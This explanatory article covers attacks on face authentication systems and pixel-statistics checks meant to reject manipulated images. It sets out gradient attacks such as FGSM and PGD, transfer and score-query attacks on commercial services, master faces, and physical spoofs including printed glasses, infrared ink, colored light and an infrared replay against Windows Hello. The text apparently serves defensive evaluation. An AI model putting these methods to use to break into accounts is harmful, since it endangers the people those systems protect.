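# Adversarial and manipulated face images in face authentication, and rejecting them by pixel statistics

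## How a face login decides, and where an image check sits

Face authentication uses an image of a person's face to decide whether to unlock a device, open a door or grant access to an account. Its core task is face verification, which means deciding whether a new face image shows the same person as the image enrolled for one claimed identity. The system took or received that enrolled image when the user signed up. Face identification instead searches a gallery of people for the most likely match.

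A verification system sometimes accepts the wrong person because two faces look alike or because someone has manipulated the image. Attackers make small computed changes to pixel values, hold photographs or masks up to the camera, or feed the software a prepared video in place of the camera's own. One proposed safeguard, a pixel-distribution check, computes statistics from the pixel values of each incoming image, compares them with the same statistics for genuine captures, and rejects the image if they are unusual. Whether such a check can work depends partly on what happens to an image between the camera and the decision.

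### From the camera to a similarity score

In *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) assembled a typical verification system from publicly available parts. At login, the camera captures a frame, and a face detector locates the face and returns a box around it. Mahmoudifar used MTCNN, a detector with three stages. The first proposes regions that may contain a face, the second refines them, and the third outputs a final box and the positions of landmarks such as the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth.

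Next, the software aligns the picture, using the landmarks to rotate, scale and crop it so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same place in every image. In this system the result is a crop of 160 by 160 pixels. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an influential face recognition network, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

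A second neural network then turns the aligned crop into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that images of the same person lie closer together than images of different people. Mahmoudifar's network produces 512 numbers. Together they represent identity, but no single number stands for a trait such as the width of the nose. Systems compare embeddings rather than raw pixels because a change of lighting, pose or camera can alter almost every pixel in a picture of the same face. Training makes the embedding depend on such changes as little as possible, whereas a pixel statistic responds to them. The check and the matcher therefore use largely different information from the same image.

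The last step is the comparison. Many systems, including Mahmoudifar's, use cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the two embeddings' corresponding entries. Each factor in the denominator is the length of one embedding, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two embeddings, so doubling every entry in one of them doesn't change it. The system accepts the login if the similarity reaches the match threshold and refuses it otherwise.

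Suppose the threshold is 0.40 and an embedding has three numbers instead of 512. The enrolled embedding is (1, 2, 2). A new image gives (2, −1, 2). The dot product is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4 and both embeddings have length 3, so the similarity is 4/9, or 0.44, and the system accepts the image. Another image gives (3, 0, 0), with a similarity of 3/9, or 0.33, and the system rejects it. An attacker who submitted that second image would need to raise the similarity by only 0.07, which would not require reproducing the enrolled person's face.

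### What the match threshold trades away

Two error rates describe how well a matcher works at a given threshold. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it rejects. Mahmoudifar and many others call these the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate.

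Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. In the example above, a threshold of 0.30 would accept both images and a threshold of 0.45 would reject both. In an invented test with 10,000 genuine pairs and 10,000 pairs of different people, a matcher with a threshold of 0.40 might accept 10 pairs of different people and refuse 90 genuine pairs. Raising the threshold to 0.50 might cut the false matches to 1 but increase the refusals of genuine pairs to 400, while lowering it to 0.30 might give 120 false matches and only 20 refusals. Mahmoudifar chose the point at which the two rates are about equal, known as the equal error rate, using one set of images to find the threshold and a separate set to test it. A bank or a secure building would normally accept more refusals in return for fewer false matches. A threshold of 0.40 is meaningful only for a particular matcher, because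 different networks spread their similarity scores differently.

The usual reference for current error rates is the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests algorithms that developers submit. Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* summarizes the results as of October 19, 2026. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and competes in the evaluation, but the figures it reports put other developers ahead of it. The table below shows three of the scenarios.

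| Images compared | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa photographs with border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with head angles at least 45 degrees apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photographs with kiosk photographs | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

The kiosk row is probably the closest to an unattended door. No operator supervised those captures, many of the faces tilt downward, and some are partly outside the frame. Even the best algorithm refused about one genuine pair in 30, at a false match rate ten times looser than in the other two rows. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts errors in NIST's tests at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, which evidently matter a great deal. Singal (2026), in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification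 accuracy race is tightening*, observed in August that the leading algorithms are converging on the mature benchmarks, and that competition is moving to difficult captures and to differences between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* tabulates how both error rates vary with age, sex and race, and Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, still described these differences as persistent in September. A single threshold can therefore give different groups different levels of security and convenience.

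Operators rarely need a false match rate as low as one in a million. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, a draft revision of NIST's digital identity guidelines tightened the required rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. These rates are measured on ordinary photographs of different people, none of whom tried to defeat the matcher, so they do not measure the chance that a deliberate attack succeeds. A prepared image can easily defeat a matcher that has an excellent score in the evaluation.

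### How an image can be altered, and where

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output, often by amounts a person would not notice. Studies usually state the limit on this change as a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the most an attack may alter any pixel value. Ordinary images store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets a value of 120 end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget limits only the size of each change, so an attack may alter every pixel. Studies may use different pixel scales, so their budgets can't always be compared directly. Mahmoudifar's largest budget is 0.010 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is only about 1.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

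An attacker may want the system to accept them as someone else (impersonation) or to fail to recognize them (dodging, which Kilany and Mahfouz call obfuscation). Impersonation is the main concern for a login, because someone who dodges is simply denied access. Dodging matters more when the comparison is meant to catch people, such as those applying for a second driving license under another name.

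Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. An attacker with white-box access has the matcher's architecture and parameters, and can calculate directly how each pixel affects the similarity. An attacker with black-box access doesn't have these details, but can query the system and observe its answers, or prepare the image on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. The second method often works because adversarial examples commonly affect models other than the one used to make them, a property that *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) describes as transferability. Keeping a matcher secret therefore gives only limited protection. An attacker may also know every parameter of the matcher without knowing that the image check exists.

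An altered image can reach the matcher through a presentation attack or an injection attack. In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera something such as a print, a screen, a mask or projected light. In an injection attack, the attacker replaces the camera's data with a prepared image or video. These terms describe the route, whereas "adversarial example" describes the content, so one attack can be both. For example, an attacker might inject an image with computed changes, or wear glasses printed with a computed pattern. An attacker can make alterations at four points in the system.

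| Point | What the attacker changes | Usual term | What a pixel check has to work with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | The face or object in front of the camera | Presentation attack | A real photograph of a false or altered face |
| Sensor | The camera itself, with a substitute device or software that imitates one | Injection attack | Prepared frames |
| Data path | The frame on its way from camera to matcher | Injection attack | Prepared frames, if the change comes before the check |
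| Stored template | The enrolled embedding | Template substitution | A genuine photograph of the attacker |

No pixel statistic can detect the attack in the last row, where the attacker has replaced the enrolled embedding with one of their own face. The login image is then an unaltered capture of a real person, so its pixels contain no evidence of the attack. Protecting the enrolled embedding requires access control and encryption.

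Standards bodies also treat these routes separately from ordinary matching errors. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, sets separate criteria for false acceptance, false rejection and presentation attacks in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.0.1* (2024), and adds injection attacks for remote identity verification by face. Revision 4 of NIST's digital identity guidelines also introduced requirements for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

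### Where the check runs, and what it assumes

Kilany and Mahfouz divide defenses against adversarial examples into those that change the matcher, chiefly by training it on attacked images, and those that leave the matcher alone and process its input. The second group includes methods that try to clean images or detect bad ones. A pixel-distribution check is a detector. Many detectors are classifiers trained on both genuine and adversarial images, but a pixel-distribution check can in principle be built without adversarial images, because it tests only whether an image is unusual among genuine captures.

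Only a check on raw pixels runs before inference, the step where the embedding network processes the image. Some detectors instead read the matcher's internal features, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to an embedding, so the matcher has to run first. Such a detector may be useful, but it requires access to the inside of the matcher, which the buyer of a closed commercial product may not have, and it may need rebuilding whenever the vendor updates the network. A check on raw pixels avoids these dependencies.

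An image check can measure either the full frame from the camera or the aligned crop just before the embedding network. In the second position, the face detector has already run, and it is usually a neural network too. The full frame preserves more of the camera's original noise, but much of the frame may be background. The crop is what the matcher receives, but scaling and rotation have already blended neighboring pixels, and the genuine images used for comparison must be aligned and cropped the same way. The position also determines which attacks the check can detect. Mahmoudifar generated perturbations on aligned crops, after detection, so a check on the full frame would have measured an unaltered image in every one of those attacks.

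Wherever it sits, the check rests on two premises:

1. Attacks leave unusual pixel statistics.
2. Genuine captures do not.

The check accepts attacks that violate the first premise and rejects legitimate users whose genuine images violate the second. Both premises are empirical and can hold for one camera or type of attack but fail for another.

There is some reason to think that an adversarial perturbation will give an image unusual pixel statistics. The attacker chooses the perturbation for its effect on an embedding, and that calculation doesn't make the result resemble camera noise. But a change of one or two steps out of 255 is hard to distinguish from that noise, and an attacker who knows about the check can try to keep the statistics normal. In a presentation attack, a real camera takes the picture, so many of its pixel statistics may be ordinary even though the face is false.

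The second premise is hard to satisfy because genuine captures vary so much. Neurotechnology describes strong background light, under-exposed faces and faces cut off by the edge of the frame in the border photographs, all of which were taken of cooperative travelers with an operator present. An unmanipulated image can therefore be unusual in any of these ways. Modern matchers also refuse so few genuine users that even a small rate of false rejections by the check matters. If a matcher refuses 0.14% of genuine pairs, a check that refuses 1% of genuine images would turn away about seven times as many legitimate users as the matcher.

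## Small pixel changes that make the matcher accept the wrong person

An attacker who submits a photograph of their own face usually gets a low similarity to someone else's enrolled embedding, perhaps 0.10 where the match threshold is 0.40. To pass, they must change the pixels to raise the similarity by 0.30. If they have the matcher's parameters, they can calculate such a change directly.

### One step along the gradient

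The attacker wants to raise the similarity s(f(x), e), where *x* is the attacker's image, *f* is the network that turns an image into an embedding, and *e* is the enrolled embedding. The gradient of the similarity with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓs, lists how fast the similarity changes as each pixel value increases. Standard machine learning software computes the whole list at once, because training a network requires the same kind of calculation.

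The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy described in 2014, uses only the signs of these entries:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ s(f(x), e))

The attack raises a pixel value by the full perturbation budget ε where the gradient entry is positive and lowers it by the same amount where the entry is negative. To dodge recognition, an attacker compares the image with their own enrolled embedding and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

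An example with invented gradients shows why tiny changes are enough. An aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 37,632 values. Suppose that changing one value by one gray level shifts the similarity by 0.000005 on average. If the attacker changes every value by 2 levels, each in the helpful direction, the similarity rises by

37,632 × 2 × 0.000005 ≈ 0.38

This raises the pair's similarity from 0.10 to 0.48, above the threshold of 0.40. Each pixel contributes little, but the contributions add up because they all have the same sign. If every value instead moves up or down by 2 levels at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the similarity typically shifts by √37,632 × 2 × 0.000005, or about 0.002. The attack therefore moves the similarity almost 200 times as far as random noise of the same size. A statistic that measures only the strength of the noise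 would give nearly the same value for both images.

The calculation is a linear approximation that assumes the gradient stays the same while the pixels change. With a budget of 5 levels, it gives an impossible similarity of 1.04. In a real network, the gradient changes with every step, and a single large step can overshoot.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

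x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ s(f(xₖ), e)) )

Here α is the step size. "Clip" moves any pixel value more than ε from the original back to that limit, and keeps every value between 0 and 255.

For example, an attack might start with pixel values of 120, 64 and 200, a budget of 2 and a step of 1. If the gradient's signs are plus, minus and plus, the first step gives 121, 63 and 201. If the third sign then turns negative, the second step gives 122, 62 and 200. A third step with the same signs would give 123, 61 and 199, but the first two values have already reached their limits, so the result is 122, 62 and 199. FGSM would have moved the third value to 202 in a single step.

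Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) give typical settings in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*. One of their attacks takes 100 steps of 0.12 levels within a budget of 8. It also uses momentum, so each step follows a running sum of past gradients and one unusual gradient doesn't send the attack off course. They studied dodging, but impersonation works the same way with the sign reversed.

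Their main finding is that an attack can fail when the target system uses a different face detector. They prepared attacks on 3,000 celebrity photographs using one detector to crop the face, then tested them on systems with the same embedding network but sometimes a different detector. Nearly every attack succeeded when the detector was the same, but success fell to as little as 22% with a different one, because the new crop shifted and rescaled the perturbation in the image the network received. Switching to a detector that crops faces similarly caused almost no loss. Even when the detector was unchanged, the perturbation moved the detected box slightly, which weakened one attack by raising the similarity between the altered image and the original from −0.58 to −0.30.

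An unusual face detector is still a weak defense, because an attacker who doesn't know how a system crops faces can prepare for several possibilities at once. When Croft and colleagues averaged the gradient over several detectors and resizing methods, the attack's success rate in one of the harder cases rose from 66% to 90%.

Whether the pixels of such an image look unusual depends mostly on the budget. Suppose a camera's own noise has a standard deviation of 3 levels. Changing every pixel by 2 levels, independently of the noise, raises this to √(3² + 2²), or 3.6, and a slightly darker room could easily do the same. A change of 8 levels at every pixel would raise it to 8.5, which is much easier to notice. PGD often changes some pixels by less than the full budget, so its effect can be smaller. An attacker can also add a term to the calculation to keep chosen statistics normal. One attack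 that Croft and colleagues tested was published with an optional term of this kind, but they left it off.

### Preparing the image on another model

An attacker without the matcher's parameters can calculate the perturbation on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the matcher. In the method Tong, Chen and colleagues describe in *FACESEC*, the attacker collects face images, trains a substitute network for the same task, and runs a white-box attack on it. Using momentum in the attack makes the perturbation more likely to transfer. Attacking several substitutes with different architectures together also helps, because a change that fools all of them probably exploits something they share with the target. Across five face recognition systems, Tong and colleagues found that knowing the target's architecture helped the attacker considerably more than knowing its training data, so building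 a system on a well-known published architecture gives attackers the more useful information.

Transfer can nevertheless fail badly. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) ran a 20-step PGD dodging attack on one model and tried the images on another. They limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. With the larger of the two limits they tested, the attack succeeded on the first model for 99.8% of images from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a common test set of photographs from the web, and 87.6% worked on the second model. On FairFace, a demographically balanced set, success on the first model was again 99.8%, but only 5.3% transferred. They attribute this to most public training data showing white faces, which makes different models agree closely about those faces and much less about others. This is plausible,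 and it means that a transfer rate measured on LFW may be a poor guide to the rate for a system with a different population of users.

More recent attacks often drop the limit on pixel changes and generate a new face image instead. *Adv-TGD* (2026) describes one that uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. The attack adjusts the model's internal representation of a face using the gradients of three substitute matchers, and the resulting image is then tested on a fourth. In the paper's tests, unaltered images passed as the target between 0.8% and 13.6% of the time, depending on the matcher and the dataset, so any success rate from such a test includes some acceptances that required no attack.

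### Asking the matcher for scores

An attacker who can submit images and see the similarity score can instead make small changes to an image and keep the ones that raise the score. Repeating this many times approximates the gradient without access to the parameters.

These attacks are difficult because they need many queries. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, list earlier attacks of this type that needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries. When they restricted three of these attacks to 100 queries, the success rate was only about 1%, even at a fairly loose false match rate of 1 in 10,000. A service that keeps a record of queries can also detect a long run of related ones from the sequence alone, whatever the pixel statistics of each image.

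The 2025 study avoids this by choosing all of its queries in advance. The attacker needs a face recognition model of their own and an inverse model, which is a network that draws a face to fit a given embedding. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker generates 100 reference faces whose embeddings point in very different directions.
2. The target service compares each reference face with the target's image and returns 100 scores.
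3. The attacker converts these scores into cosine similarities and calculates which mixture of the 100 reference embeddings best fits them.
4. The inverse model draws a face with that embedding.

No query depends on the result of an earlier one, so the attacker can submit all 100 images together. The method also uses the scores between all pairs of reference faces, which the attacker collects once and reuses for every target.

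100 scores are enough because the attacker only needs to recover part of the embedding. An embedding of *d* numbers is a direction in *d*-dimensional space, and *k* scores are enough to recover the part of it that lies in a *k*-dimensional subspace. For an embedding in a random direction, the cosine similarity between the recovered part and the whole is about √(k/d). With 100 scores and an embedding of 512 numbers, this is 0.44, which is above the match thresholds of the open models in the study (about 0.18 to 0.24).

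Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on CompareFaces, a commercial service from Amazon Web Services that returns a confidence score from 0 to 100. They counted an attack as successful only if the service accepted the generated face as the target and also classified it as having a chosen attribute that the target lacked, such as a face classified as male but accepted as a particular woman. At the service's default threshold of 80, their better inverse model succeeded for 86% to 94% of targets in LFW and FairFace. At 99, the threshold Amazon recommends for law enforcement, it succeeded for 4.5% to 13.7%. On FairFace, images prepared without any queries almost never worked, so nearly all of the attack's success there depended on the scores the service returned.

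Results on a similar service from the Chinese company Tencent were more mixed. At the lower of two thresholds, the attack succeeded for 56% to 82% of LFW targets, depending on the attribute. For one attribute, images prepared without queries succeeded more often, at 92%.

### Stricter thresholds

Raising the threshold seems an easy remedy, based on the 2025 results and the formula above. An attacker needs about dτ² scores to pass a threshold τ, so with 512 numbers a threshold of 0.34 takes about 60 scores and one of 0.54 takes about 150. The open models in the 2026 study had a false match rate of one in a million at thresholds between 0.52 and 0.55. At thresholds that high, an attacker limited to 100 queries should fail.

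Kim and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Hanyang University, showed that this protection was much weaker than the formula implied. The formula assumes that embeddings are spread evenly over all directions, but those of real faces vary much more in some directions than in others. Their attack used reference faces chosen along the 100 directions in which faces vary most. They also corrected for differences between the attacker's model and the target, and built a more accurate inverse model. With 100 scores per target, the attack succeeded against AWS at the threshold of 99 for 92.8% of LFW targets, and for 95% and 97% of targets in two other test sets. When they reran an earlier attack of the same kind on the same version of the service, its success rate was 0.3%. The new attack's success rate at this threshold stayed low until about 50 queries and then rose sharply.

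The attack succeeded 33% to 89% of the time against open models at a false match rate of one in a million. The rate was lowest for the model whose architecture, training method and training data all differed from the attacker's. The choice of matcher can therefore matter more than the threshold. The attack succeeded even less often, 0.13% of the time, against a model trained to remain accurate at stricter thresholds.

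Both studies submitted image files directly to a service that returned scores. A login screen normally shows only "accepted" or "refused", which stops this attack unless the attacker can see the scores some other way, for example, as an employee with access to the raw responses. Hiding scores from users takes little effort and is worth doing.

The pixels of these faces probably do look unusual. A network generated all of the faces, so they contain no noise from a camera sensor, and the most successful inverse model produces images of only 128 by 128 pixels. They all passed the AWS face detector, but that tests for the presence of a face, which is much easier than resembling a genuine capture. The attacker can improve the images somewhat, because the 2026 attack still succeeded 54% of the time at the threshold of 99 with an inverse model that produces images of 512 by 512 pixels.

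Pixel checks also need to examine enrolled images, not just live captures. In a further test, Kim and colleagues (2025) generated faces from their own selfies, used them as profile pictures on the dating apps Bumble, Badoo and Tinder, and then passed live face verification with their real faces. Only the profile pictures were false, so a check of the live captures alone would have found nothing wrong.

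### Random inputs

The attacks so far aim at a particular person's embedding, but some biometric models also accept inputs that resemble nobody. Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, built systems in which each user has their own classifier, trained to separate that user's embeddings from other people's. For faces, they used 512-number FaceNet embeddings of 100 people, with about 450 photographs each. They submitted a million random embeddings to each classifier to estimate its acceptance region, the fraction of all possible embeddings that would pass as the user. They also generated 100,000 images with random pixel values and ran them through the whole system.

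| Classifier | Equal error rate | Random embeddings accepted | Random-pixel images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 3% | 78% | 2% |
| Support vector machine, flat boundary | 5% | 15% | 12% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 4% | 1% | 9% |
| Neural network | 9.5% | 10% | 10% |

With the random forest, an attacker who knew only the length of the embedding would get in within two attempts on average, although the system wrongly accepted only about 3% of other people's real faces. The false positive rate covers only real faces, whose embeddings occupy a tiny part of the space of possible embeddings. Training doesn't penalize a classifier for what it accepts in the rest of that space. For example, if one user's values on a scale from 0 to 1 all lie below 0.5 and everyone else's lie above it, a boundary at 0.5 makes no errors on real data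 but accepts half of all random values.

The remedy is to include random inputs in the training data as examples to reject. For the random forest, this cut the acceptance rate for random embeddings from 78% to about zero without raising the forest's error rate. Random-pixel images had to be added separately, because their embeddings lie in a small region that almost never contains random embeddings.

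Systems that compare two embeddings by cosine similarity do not train a classifier for each user. Zhao and colleagues tested this kind of matching on synthetic data and found an acceptance region close to zero in size, though with a higher error rate. A small region is expected in theory, because the similarity between a fixed embedding of 512 numbers and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√512, or about 0.044, which puts a threshold of 0.40 about nine standard deviations above the mean. The attack is mainly a concern for systems that train a classifier on top of the embeddings.

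A pixel check would easily detect random-pixel images because their neighboring pixels are unrelated, whereas those in a photograph are usually similar. A face detector should also reject these images, since they contain no face. But if a service accepts embeddings computed on the user's device, an attacker can bypass image checks by submitting a random embedding directly, since it has no pixels to check.

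### Master faces

A master face is an image that matches many different people, so an attacker can try it on an account without knowing anything about the owner. Master faces are possible because embeddings cluster, and a face in a crowded region lies close to more people than one in an empty region. Later studies found that early master faces worked mainly on outdated matchers and did no better than randomly chosen faces on modern ones. This is partly because a face tuned to one model's clusters is rarely in a crowded region of another's.

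Paik and Hwang (2026) reopened the question in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*. Many companies build their face login on a commercial service and disclose which one. An attacker can buy access to the same service and get similarity scores for pairs of public photographs. Similarity depends only on the angle between two embeddings, so with enough scores the attacker can work out where the service places faces relative to one another, which is all the attack needs. The attacker then looks for a few points that together lie close to as many faces as possible, and reconstructs an image from each. For AWS, this had a one-time cost of about $100.

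The table shows the share of LFW faces that AWS matched with at least one of the attacker's images.

| False match rate | Attempts | Random faces | Master faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 0.49% | 1.37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 2.92% | 5.22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 0.14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.29% | 0.82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 0.007% | 0.046% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 0.04% | 0.11% |

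In every row, master faces succeed 1.8 to 6.6 times as often as random ones, and up to 9.5 times as often against open models. The largest factors are the least certain because they are based on very few matches. In the strictest test on a second dataset of 10,572 faces, the attack's success rate is 0.014%, or one or two people.

The risk remains small for a single account, but it grows quickly when a system compares each visitor with everyone enrolled, as an office door might. If the chance of matching one person is ρ, the chance of matching at least one of N people is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᴺ, assuming their faces are independent. With 100 employees, 30 attempts and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, random faces would open the door about 26% of the time and master faces about 56%. Limiting the number of attempts is an effective defense against both.

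The master faces made for AWS look like ordinary white men, but they also matched women and people of other races, so a human inspector could not tell whom they can impersonate. Their pixels should be about as unusual as those of the other generated faces, since the main version came from the same kind of inverse model at 128 by 128 pixels. But Paik and Hwang tested only digital files. A printed master face held up to a camera would have ordinary sensor noise, like any other presentation attack.

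## Attacks in front of the camera and attacks that replace its feed

An attacker in front of the camera can change only the scene, not individual pixel values, and the resulting image also depends on lighting, distance and angle. A perturbation of 2 levels out of 255 would rarely be preserved in that image, because printing, lighting and sensor noise usually change pixel values by more than that. These attacks therefore make much larger changes. Some cover part of the attacker's face with a strong pattern, and others show the camera a picture of the enrolled person.

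### Patterns worn on the face

The best-known early example is a pair of printed eyeglass frames from 2016. In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues used the matcher's gradients to calculate a color pattern, as in a digital attack, but changed only the pixels covered by the frames. They then printed the frames and wore them in front of a camera. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich in 87.87% of attempts, a South Asian woman passed as a Middle Eastern man in 88%, and a third wearer passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16.13%. When the goal was dodging, all three succeeded in at least 80% of attempts.

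These attackers knew every parameter of the network. The networks also classified each face as one of a fixed list of 10 or 143 people, so an impersonation could succeed by giving the target the highest probability. Passing the match threshold of a login may be harder, so the rates do not carry over directly. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018) later improved the glasses in *Adversarial Generative Nets*, and Tong and colleagues used them as their standard example of a physical attack. Cohen and Sharif (2023) adapted printed glasses to near-infrared cameras in *Accessorize in the Dark*. Many access-control systems use these cameras because they work in the dark.

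Printed glasses are conspicuous. *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (Xie, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses a transparent ink that absorbs near-infrared light. People nearby can hardly see the ink, but an infrared camera records it as dark patches on the skin. The method uses only the network's identity scores to search for patch shapes and positions that mislead it.

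In a test of the ink on a 35-second video of a volunteer turning their head, four networks misidentified an average of 82% of the frames, compared with 64% for printed glasses. But ink in random places also caused errors in about 46% of frames, so much of the effect came from covering parts of the face. The patches worked this well only because the search included a simulation of how skin reflects infrared light. Without the simulation, the average fell to about 45%, no better than random ink.

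These results are mostly about dodging. For impersonation, Xie and colleagues report success rates only for digitally altered images. The rates averaged 52%, and success again meant that the target scored highest on a list.

The camera captures a worn pattern along with the rest of the scene and adds the same noise to it as to the skin around it, so a statistic that measures noise should have a normal value. The pattern's colors or brightness may be unusual, but only in a small area. If glasses cover 6% of the aligned crop and are 60 levels brighter than the skin they hide, they raise the crop's average brightness by 3.6 levels, and switching on a lamp could easily do the same. Statistics for separate regions of the face would change more, but they would also respond to ordinary colorful glasses, beards and shadows.

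### Colored light on a printed photograph

An attacker who holds up a photograph of the enrolled person does not need to fool the matcher, because the photograph shows the right face. The main obstacle is presentation attack detection (also called liveness detection or anti-spoofing), which is usually a classifier that distinguishes a live face from a copy.

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that colored light on a print can defeat such a classifier. The attack, AdvColor, adjusts only the strengths of red, green and blue, so the search is small. The simplest digital version needed an average of 34 queries to the anti-spoofing model. Finding a color that also worked under varying light, angle and distance took about 24,000 queries, all in simulation.

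The test system had an anti-spoofing model, a model that rejected poor-quality images, and a matcher. Without colored light, 7% of the photographed prints passed the anti-spoofing model. With colored light, 96% passed it in the best arrangement of light and camera, and 88% passed the whole system. A few colors worked on most photographs, so an attacker wouldn't have to search for new colors for each target.

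The attack succeeded much less often against commercial products. Cao and colleagues submitted 500 photographs taken under random colors to two commercial anti-spoofing models, and only 10.6% and 3.2% passed. They did not optimize the colors for these products, so an attacker who did might succeed more often. They also mention obstacles outside the models. Images had to include the area around the face, which exposed the edges of the paper, and one product was very sensitive to the lighting.

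This attack changes pixel statistics more than any other in this section. If a patch of skin has red, green and blue values of 200, 150 and 120 in white light, a light with little green might reduce the green value to 30. The ratio of green to red then falls from 0.75 to 0.15, and it changes similarly across the whole face. This makes the face's average color unusual, though sensor noise remains ordinary.

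Even so, two existing detectors for adversarial examples had AUCs of only 0.71 and 0.52 against AdvColor. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a detector gives a random attack image a more suspicious score than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Both detectors are general-purpose, and measuring average color directly would probably work better, but it would also reject some legitimate users lit by a neon sign or a bright screen.

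Many studies of adversarial examples try to keep the change to the image invisible, but this matters little at an unattended door. Cao and colleagues surveyed 40 people who worked in industry, and 78% considered attacks with no limit on pixel changes more harmful in practice than attacks with one. This is weak evidence about expert opinion because the respondents came from an online marketplace for small tasks, but the majority's view is reasonable.

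### A reflected face

Pepper's Ghost is a nineteenth-century theater illusion in which a sheet of glass reflects a hidden figure so that it appears to stand on the stage. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used the same effect to lay a reflection of one person's face over another's. The camera records a weighted sum of the two:

captured image = (1 − R) · attacker's face + R · projected face

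R is the share of light that the glass reflects, estimated at 9%. The projected face can still be prominent if it is bright enough. If it is ten times as bright as the attacker's face, it contributes 0.9 units of light for every 0.91 from the attacker, so the camera records a nearly even blend.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka tested 100 such pairings on five open matchers. ArcFace, a widely used model, accepted 32.75% of frames as someone other than the attacker. The table below separates frames that matched the projected person from those that matched an unrelated third person.

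| Matcher | Projected person, FMR 5% | Third person, FMR 5% | Projected person, FMR 1% | Third person, FMR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 6.73% | 25.34% | 0% | 13.46% |
| VGG-Face | 6.07% | 20.35% | 2.84% | 0.38% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 0% | 7.26% | 0% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 0% | 5.52% | 0% |
| MagFace | 0.47% | 0.08% | 0% | 0.04% |

For a login to one account, only matches to the projected person matter. At the stricter setting, ArcFace never accepted a frame as that person, while buffalo_l accepted 7.26% of frames. buffalo_l accepted at least one frame in 27 of 100 videos, which is a better measure of the risk if a system keeps trying new frames until one matches. Matches to a third person would be common even with ordinary photographs at a false match rate of 5%. A stranger's photograph would match at least one of 98 other people about 99% of the time, if their faces were independent.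 Both settings are very loose. Even the stricter one, at 1%, allows 100 times the false match rate of 1 in 10,000 in NIST's draft guidelines. A stricter threshold would presumably stop more of these frames.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a reflection over a living face would pass liveness detection. The attackers' faces were photographs on a laptop screen, which a liveness detector should reject, but the three detectors tested accepted 90% to 95% of these frames even without a reflection. They classified between 80% and 96% of strong attack frames as live, and two of the three accepted fewer frames when the reflection was at full strength.

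The light from the two faces combines before the sensor records it, so the camera's noise is the same as in any other picture of similar brightness. A pixel check would have to rely on other signs, such as reduced contrast or the overlapping outlines of two faces.

### An infrared replay against Windows Hello

The clearest recent example from a widely used product is Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system for Windows computers. Its camera modules contain an infrared light, a near-infrared camera and an ordinary color camera, but by default Windows Hello relied on the infrared camera alone, so that people could sign in when it was dark or when a shutter covered the color camera. Relying on infrared also seemed to rule out video replays, because ordinary screens emit almost no near-infrared light and look black to the infrared camera.

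Hu, Wang and Chang (2025), in *Red Bleed*, showed that this protection could fail. They modified a commercial display to show infrared video, with less than $400 of parts, and played recordings of enrolled users to the camera. They did not need to know how Windows Hello works internally. They note that worn patterns and similar attacks often require knowledge of the matcher and may not get past anti-spoofing.

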